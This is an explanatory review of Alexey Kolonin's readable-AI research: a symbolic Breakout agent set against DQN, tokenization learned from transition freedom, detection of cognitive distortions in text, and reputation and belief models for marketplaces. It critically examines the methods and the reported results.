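A player of Breakout has five lives and can score at most 864 points. Kolonin ran all his experiments on two laptops over about six weeks. The program processed 100–200 frames per second, faster than the game's normal 60, and each batch of 1,000 games took 4 to 18 hours.

Hand-written code finds the ball and the paddle on the screen and gives the agent only their horizontal positions. The agent gets no information about the bricks, or even the ball's height.

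In the first phase, Kolonin checked whether the graph could store a good strategy. He wrote a controller that moved the paddle according to the ball's position, and it averaged 553 points over 100 games. He then gave the agent the memories from those games. Without further learning, the agent averaged 544, and when he let it keep learning from rewards, its average rose to 839. So the graph can store a strong strategy, and the agent can improve on it. But the controller's score suggests that Breakout is fairly easy once a program has the positions of the ball and the paddle.

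In the second phase, the agent learned from scratch. Most runs averaged between 15 and 60 over 1,000 games. In a few, the agent passed 400 after several hundred games. When Kolonin let it play up to 19,000 more, it stayed around that level and occasionally reached the maximum of 864. These are the study's most impressive results, but nobody can reproduce them exactly because Kolonin had not fixed the random seed, the starting number that determines a program's random choices.

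He fixed it in the third phase. Across 30 seeds, the agent's average over 1,000 games ranged from 3 to 30. These averages include the early games, when the agent was still learning. In the test by Mnih and colleagues, a human expert scored 31 after about two hours of practice.

Kolonin then used the best of the 30 seeds to choose the program's settings. For the final runs of 5,000 games, he picked the seeds with the highest and lowest averages and one in between. He reports an average of 120 points after 30 million frames and 196 after 41 million, which would take about eight days of continuous play at normal speed.

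One setting he tested was whether the agent should learn from penalties. Unlike in the ping-pong test, it did best when it gave rewards and penalties equal weight. He ran this test on a single seed, so the difference may not be reliable. A possible explanation is that the Breakout agent ignores any link whose utility is below zero and moves at random if it has no other option, so a penalty makes it try something new.

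### The comparison with neural networks

Kolonin argues that, with certain seeds, his agent learns at least as efficiently as DQN. He compares its 196 points after 41 million frames with DQN's 168 points after 50 million. But elsewhere in the same paper, he states that DQN trained for 5.4 million frames.

Neither figure is correct. Mnih and colleagues trained their network for 10 million frames. Kolonin appears to have reached 5.4 million by treating each of 50 training periods as half an hour of play, but Mnih and colleagues meant half an hour of computing time. The figure of 50 million may come from a later version of DQN. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which replicated that version, used 50 million training steps of four frames each and lists a score of 401 for the original.

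The 2013 DQN chose an action only on every fourth frame. If the 10 million frames are just those the network saw, the game ran for about 40 million, and the two systems had nearly the same amount of play. If they are all the frames of the game, DQN needed only about a quarter as much play as Kolonin's agent. Kolonin's agent shows no clear advantage in efficiency on either reading, especially since he compares a favourable run with DQN's reported average.

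The two programs also had very different tasks. DQN received raw pixels and had to learn to recognize the ball. Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and learning method for seven games, while Kolonin's vision code works for only one. He acknowledges that this code may give his agent an unfair advantage.

A fairer comparison is with other programs that had similar help. Mnih and colleagues list an earlier system that also relied on a hand-written object detector. Its best Breakout game scored 52, far below the average of 196 for Kolonin's agent. Kolonin also cites MARTI-5, a 2025 system by Pivovarov and Shumsky that learns interpretable symbols, which averaged 50 after about 170 million frames.

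The best neural systems score well above all of these. According to Kolonin's own review, MuZero scored the maximum of 864, R2D2 and Never Give Up also reached it under some test conditions, and Agent57 scored 790. A perfect score did not necessarily take a huge amount of training. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a neural method, A3C, that reached one within 30 million frames, after training overnight.

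Kolonin's study supports the claim that a program with a readable memory can learn to play a game well on an ordinary laptop, at least on some runs, if a person first tells it which objects matter. That might be enough for home automation, one of the uses he has in mind, where a heating system may have only a few sensors, but a robot in a busy street would have to work out for itself which objects matter.

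### Brain Principles Programming

An earlier project suggests how an agent might do this without hand-written code. Kolonin worked on it with Evgenii Vityaev, a mathematician at Novosibirsk State University and the Sobolev Institute of Mathematics, and with Sberbank's Neuroscience Lab. The bank says the lab studies how people perceive information and how customers behave, and uses customer data to create personalised offers.

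The project started from a Russian monograph on strong AI that set out five principles of how the brain handles information. In *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming*, Kolonin, Kurpatov and colleagues (2022) illustrate them with a person in a grocery shop who holds a round object with eyes closed. From very little evidence, the brain produces several guesses, such as an orange, a billiard ball and an apple. It compares them with what the hand feels and finds the object too hard for an orange and too light for a billiard ball. It combines this with the smell and the memory of being in a shop, lets the strongest guess suppress the others, and recognises an apple.

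The monograph expressed these principles in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but this was not enough to write a program from. In *Brain Principles Programming* (2022), Vityaev, Kolonin and colleagues supplied algorithms based on Vityaev's earlier work. Their program starts with some observed features and rules learned from data. It adds features that the rules predict and removes those that the rules contradict, as long as each change makes the set of features more consistent. When no change can improve consistency further, the remaining features define a concept.

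They applied the method to 2,784 users of a social network, described by 36 characteristics, and found 21 types of user. One type consisted of married women living in their home town who put family first and disliked smoking and alcohol. People can read such a description and check the rules behind it. The program also uses a statistical test to discard rules that could be due to chance. The Breakout agent has no such test and will follow a link it has seen only once.

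Kolonin and colleagues proposed that an agent could learn ping-pong in stages with these methods. It would first learn to tell moving objects from still ones, then to control the racket, hit the ball, and finally win. The first stage would do the job of the hand-written vision code in Breakout, but they did not report building it. Their other examples were a chatbot that makes a preliminary diagnosis for a psychotherapist, a program that chooses which products to offer a bank's customers, and an assistant that assigns staff to tasks. The therapy session they printed was imaginary. They left full testing on real problems to future work, as did the Russian version a year later, *Cognitive Architecture for Decision-Making Based on Brain Principles Programming (in Russian)* (2023).

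## Readable models of language, reputation and markets

Kolonin has also tried to build readable models of human language, trust and financial markets, which are all much less orderly than a video game. He has worked longest on language, where LLMs have most changed how his results look.

### The baby Turing test

In the mid-1980s the linguist Barbara Partee described the kind of machine linguists would want. It would start with no particular language and learn whichever one the people around it spoke, with no more explicit teaching than a child gets. She called this challenge the "baby Turing test" and considered it harder than Turing's.

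In 2020 Kolonin adapted the idea for developing Aigents. A programmer writes a script in which a tester asks the agent for something it can't do, teaches it, and then checks that it has learned. The scripts are in Aigents Language, a simplified English with strict grammar that Kolonin modelled on Turtle, a notation for knowledge graphs. Each sentence queries or changes the agent's graph. Words are only labels for things in the graph, so the agent can turn "Alan is scientist" into Russian by swapping the labels.

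One script is about Alan Turing. The tester asks for the first name of someone with the surname Turing, but the agent has no answer and no concept of a person. The tester tells it that a person has a first name and a last name, then enters Alan Turing as an example. The agent can now give his first name. When the tester asks for his birth date, the agent again has no answer. The tester adds birth dates to the properties of a person and supplies 23 June 1912, and the agent then returns the date. The first half of this test is a little loose because the opening question uses "surname" and the later one "lastname", so the tester never repeats the exact question that the agent failed.

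By 2020 Kolonin had about 6,000 lines of such dialogue. Developers can rerun the scripts after each change to see whether they have broken anything. But passing them is weak evidence of general intelligence, because programmers write the expected answers first and then change the code until the agent gives them. They also build in the grammar, so the agent learns new facts and categories but not a language, and learning a language was the point of Partee's test. An ordinary database could do most of what the agent does in the Turing script.

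### Learning grammar from unlabelled text

Kolonin came closer to Partee's idea in a project within OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI software. In 2014 Linas Vepstas and Goertzel had proposed that a program could learn a language's grammar from unlabelled text and store it as a Link Grammar, which lists the links each word can form with words to its left and right. "The", for example, links to a noun on its right. People can read and correct these lists.

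The program first had to parse each sentence, or work out which words link to which. It could then group words that form similar links, such as "cat" and "dog", and write rules for each group. *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning* (Kolonin and Ramesh, 2022) reports that the later steps showed promise when the program had good parses, but that it couldn't produce good parses by itself.

The program parsed sentences using mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. It joined all the words of a sentence using the strongest links available. But words can be strongly associated without being directly linked by grammar. In "She put butter on the warm bread", this method might well join "butter" to "bread". The researchers also tried taking the links from BERT, an early neural language model, but those parses were poor too. The program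 did better on small texts with a limited vocabulary than on literature.

### Finding words with transition freedom

The grammar project also relied on ready-made rules for splitting text into words and punctuation marks, a step called tokenization. Kolonin and Ramesh wanted a program to learn this step as well, so they used transition freedom, the number of different symbols that can follow or precede a given piece of text.

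In the text "the dog bit a red hen", five different characters follow a space: d, b, a, r and h. Three follow the letter e, and no more than two follow any other letter. Five different characters also come before a space, and at most two come before any letter. A program that cuts the text wherever either count is above three will therefore cut on both sides of every space and find all six words, without any rule about spaces.

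The real program counted transitions in millions of characters of text. For English and Russian, it worked best when it looked at single characters and cut wherever transition freedom was far enough above the passage's average. For Chinese, it worked best when it looked at pairs of characters and cut at sharp peaks in transition freedom. Dropping rare transitions usually helped. Adding more training text often didn't, and the best English result came from the smallest collection.

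Kolonin and Ramesh measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the program's words that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct words that it finds). A perfect score is 1. The best English settings scored from 0.96 to 0.99, and the best Russian ones reached 1.0. The table compares the top scores with those of a program that looks words up in a dictionary.

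| Test | Transition freedom | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| English without spaces | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Russian without spaces | 0.26 | 0.72 |

The last two rows show that the program had mainly discovered what spaces and punctuation do. For English and Russian, the answer key came from a simple program that splits text at spaces and punctuation. Kolonin and Ramesh hope their method will help linguists make a first dictionary of a little-studied language from field data. But continuous speech has no spaces, and the method does badly without them.

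Another problem is that the researchers tried many combinations of settings and reported the ones that scored best on the test set of 100 sentences about personal finance. The program learned from unlabelled text, but the researchers needed the correct answers to choose its settings. The best settings did about equally well on each half of the test set, but both halves had already been used to select them.

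Kolonin (2023), in *Evolution of Efficient Symbolic Communication Codes*, looked for a way to choose settings without an answer key. He tested three measures:

- **Compression** compares the length of the text as a series of tokens, plus the length of the dictionary of tokens, with the original number of characters.
- **Anti-entropy** is 1 − *H*/log₂ *L*, where *L* is the number of different tokens and *H* is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable its tokens are. It is 0 when all tokens are equally common and rises when a few of them make up most of the text.
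- **Cross-split F1** is the agreement between two tokenizers trained on different halves of the same collection.

In English and Russian, settings that did well on these measures also tended to have a high F1. The connection was weaker in Chinese, but became clearer for compression and anti-entropy when Kolonin used 10,000 lines of test text. He concluded that languages have evolved into efficient codes, and that a program could find good settings by looking for efficiency. But when he split English words into parts such as prefixes and suffixes, higher anti-entropy went with worse results, so someone working on an unfamiliar language wouldn't know in advance which measure to trust.

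LLMs have since shown that a machine can learn grammar from unlabelled text. Most split text by byte-pair encoding, which merges characters that often occur together into longer pieces. Kolonin objects that these pieces often don't match the real parts of words, and suspects that the models' enormous size compensates for this. He may be right, but LLMs still write fluently in many languages, while the OpenCog project never got past the parsing problem. A readable grammar would still be easier to inspect. LLMs don't quite meet Partee's standard either, because they learn from far more language than any child hears.

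### Detecting distorted thinking

Kolonin has had more practical success with the narrower language task of finding cognitive distortions in people's writing, such as assuming the worst about the future or believing one knows what others think.

In *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts*, Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025) present a program that learns which words and phrases indicate each of ten distortions. In its most reliable version, a phrase's weight for a distortion is the fraction of labelled texts containing the phrase that are labelled with that distortion. If a phrase occurs in eight texts labelled "should statements" and two labelled "overgeneralization", its weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The program adds up the weights of the phrases in a new text, adjusts for length, and reports any distortion that scores above a threshold. Longer phrases take priority,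 so "not a bad thing" overrides "bad".

A therapist can read the lists, delete a misleading phrase, and see which words triggered a result. In one example, using lists from an earlier study, the program highlights "she does not believe" in a complaint about a partner and labels it "mind reading". The therapist would still have to find out whether the partner had said so.

The main data consisted of 2,530 texts from real exchanges between therapists and clients, 933 of them with no distortion. Kolonin and Arinicheva first reported an F1 of 0.47, against 0.45 for the best earlier system, a neural network, a difference within the margin of error. On a second set, which added 2,000 texts written by ChatGPT, they reported 0.9 against 0.77. The second result is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, the program may have learned ChatGPT's style.

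They had again chosen the settings that scored best on the test texts. In a 2026 revision, they set aside a fifth of the data before making any choices, and their best F1 on the real texts was 0.38. They also recalculated the earlier system's score from its published results for each distortion and got 0.32 instead of 0.45. They could not explain the discrepancy, and the earlier researchers had not released the code needed to check it, so it is unclear which system is better.

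Neither is accurate enough to diagnose anyone. In the original version, precision on the real texts ranged from 0.16 to 0.52 depending on the distortion, so for most distortions at least half the warnings were wrong. Part of the problem is the data. The sentence "I couldn't handle the workload, I'm bad at my job" appears twice in the larger set, with different labels. *A Survey of Cognitive Distortion Detection and Classification in NLP* (2025), which reviews 38 studies, found that researchers also disagree about which distortions to count and how to measure success.

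The program's best features are speed and privacy. It runs on a laptop, taking about 11 milliseconds per text, so a therapist doesn't have to send a patient's words to an outside company. To preserve that privacy, Kolonin and Arinicheva compared it only with LLMs that could run on the same laptop, and found it much faster. They didn't test it against the strongest LLMs, which can take a whole conversation into account. Another group used two LLMs to label 249,414 Russian texts in *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse using artificial intelligence* (2026), and reported agreement with experts of 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure isn't comparable with an F1 score, but it suggests that LLMs are a strong alternative where privacy rules allow them.

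### Cryptocurrency sentiment and trading

Kolonin has used the same kind of phrase matching to study cryptocurrency markets. The rule that longer phrases take priority comes from a 2022 study in which he and colleagues measured the mood of social media posts to predict prices. They later searched such posts for cognitive distortions, and Kolonin and Arinicheva report finding causal relationships between these distortions and market behavior. Such claims need caution, because bad news could make people both post gloomily and sell, and the posts would then help predict the sales without causing them.

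At the 2022 AGI conference, Kolonin and colleagues also presented an agent for market-making, which means offering to buy and sell the same asset and profiting from the difference in price. The agent tests several strategies on recent market data, trades for a while with those that did best, and then chooses again. In tests on historical data, it was likely to beat the market if its settings were well chosen. This is a major limitation, because a real trader has to choose the settings before seeing the prices. Kolonin and colleagues later extended the approach to managing a portfolio.

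### Whose ratings count

Online marketplaces depend on ratings, which are easy to fake. A scammer can create a ring of fake customers who make cheap purchases from a fake supplier and give it top marks. Kolonin designed a reputation system for SingularityNET to resist this kind of fraud. *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that multiplies each rating by the value of the purchase and by the rater's own reputation.

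Suppose Anna has a reputation of 0.9, while Boris and Vera have 0.3 each. Anna pays Boris $10 and gives him the top rating of 1. Boris pays Vera $10 and also gives her a 1. Boris earns 1 × 10 × 0.9 = 9 points, but Vera earns 1 × 10 × 0.3 = 3, because her customer has a lower reputation. The system divides each total by the highest one, which gives Boris 1 and Vera 0.33, and averages these scores with their old reputations. If old and new scores count equally, Boris rises to 0.65 and Vera to about 0.32. Anna received no ratings, so her reputation moves towards a preset level. Finally, the system rescales everyone's reputation to between 0 and 1.

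If Boris were one of Vera's false customers and paid her only $1, she would earn 0.3 points instead of 3. A scammer therefore has to spend real money on fake purchases or win the trust of reputable customers.

In *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019), Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues simulated six months of trading among 1,000 traders, a fifth of them scammers. They measured how much scammers took from honest buyers as a share of what they spent. When honest purchases were on average 100 times as large as the scammers' fake ones, the reputation system's preferred settings reduced this share from 22.2% to 12.1%. When honest purchases were only ten times as large, those settings made no difference, and some others raised the share from 2.2% to about 37%. A badly adjusted reputation system can evidently be worse than none, probably because it sends buyers to the suppliers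 with the most fake praise.

This test took into account the value of purchases but not the reputations of buyers, because the simulated buyers didn't sell anything and so were never rated. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (2022) describes judging buyers instead by how long they have been in the market or how much they have spent. These versions reduced losses most when scam campaigns were short.

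In *A Reputation System for Market Security and Equity* (2022), Kolonin, Duong and colleagues simulated a market in which 90% of traders both bought and sold, so that raters had reputations too. When buyers always chose the top supplier, their average satisfaction was 0.76 out of 1, because they never discovered when a lower-ranked supplier was better. Satisfaction rose to 0.89 when buyers chose suppliers in proportion to reputation, so that a supplier with half the score got half as many new customers. This also distributed business more fairly, reducing inequality (relative to the quality of each trader's goods) from 0.43 to 0.26.

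The result is useful to marketplace designers, but it doesn't show how much the raters' reputations contributed, because both methods used them. The scammers in these simulations also followed fixed rules, whereas a real scammer might trade honestly for months and then use the good reputation to cheat people.

### Beliefs and social evidence

In the 2026 version of his belief model, Kolonin weighs endorsements in a similar way. An agent judges a claim by multiplying two weighted averages. The first measures how well the claim fits the agent's existing beliefs, weighted by how strongly the agent holds each one. The second measures how far the agent's contacts accept the claim, weighted by how much the agent trusts each contact.

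For example, suppose a claim fits the agent's beliefs at 0.8. A contact the agent trusts at 0.9 accepts the claim, and one it trusts at 0.3 rejects it. The social average is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the claim scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The main difference from the marketplace is that each agent here sets its own trust in others, whereas the reputation system gives each trader one public score.

Because the formula multiplies the averages, a claim that no contact accepts scores zero, however well it fits the agent's other beliefs. Some people may judge claims this way, but it would be a bad rule for an AI that has to tell its users unwelcome truths. Kolonin intends to combine the formula with a separate assessment of factual evidence, which would help, but he says that combining them needs more research.

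Agents also have limited memory and time, so they can't consider every belief and every contact. Kolonin simulated the effects of these limits with five agents and six hobbies. Two agents shared one pair of hobbies, two shared another pair, and the fifth had something in common with both groups. The agents told one another their preferences in three rounds. With no limits, they all came to agree. When they dropped weak beliefs, they still agreed, but some minority hobbies disappeared, and the result was closer to the views of whoever had spoken last. When they ignored contacts who were too different from them, they split into two camps, and the fifth agent joined one of them.

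The simulation illustrates known effects such as conformity and polarisation, though Kolonin regards it as confirming them. Its outcome follows largely from its rules, since agents that keep averaging their opinions tend to agree, and agents that stop listening to those who differ tend to split. Kolonin didn't compare the simulation with data on real people.

The model helps explain why fake customers work. Kolonin lists four ways to change someone's beliefs: repeating a message, delivering it through many contacts, delivering it through one highly trusted source, and making related claims first to prepare the ground. A ring of fake customers uses the second method. In the marketplace, the value of each purchase provides some protection, since fake praise costs money. The simulated agents have no such protection. They trust others in proportion to how similar their beliefs are, so a manipulator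 could win their trust by pretending to agree.
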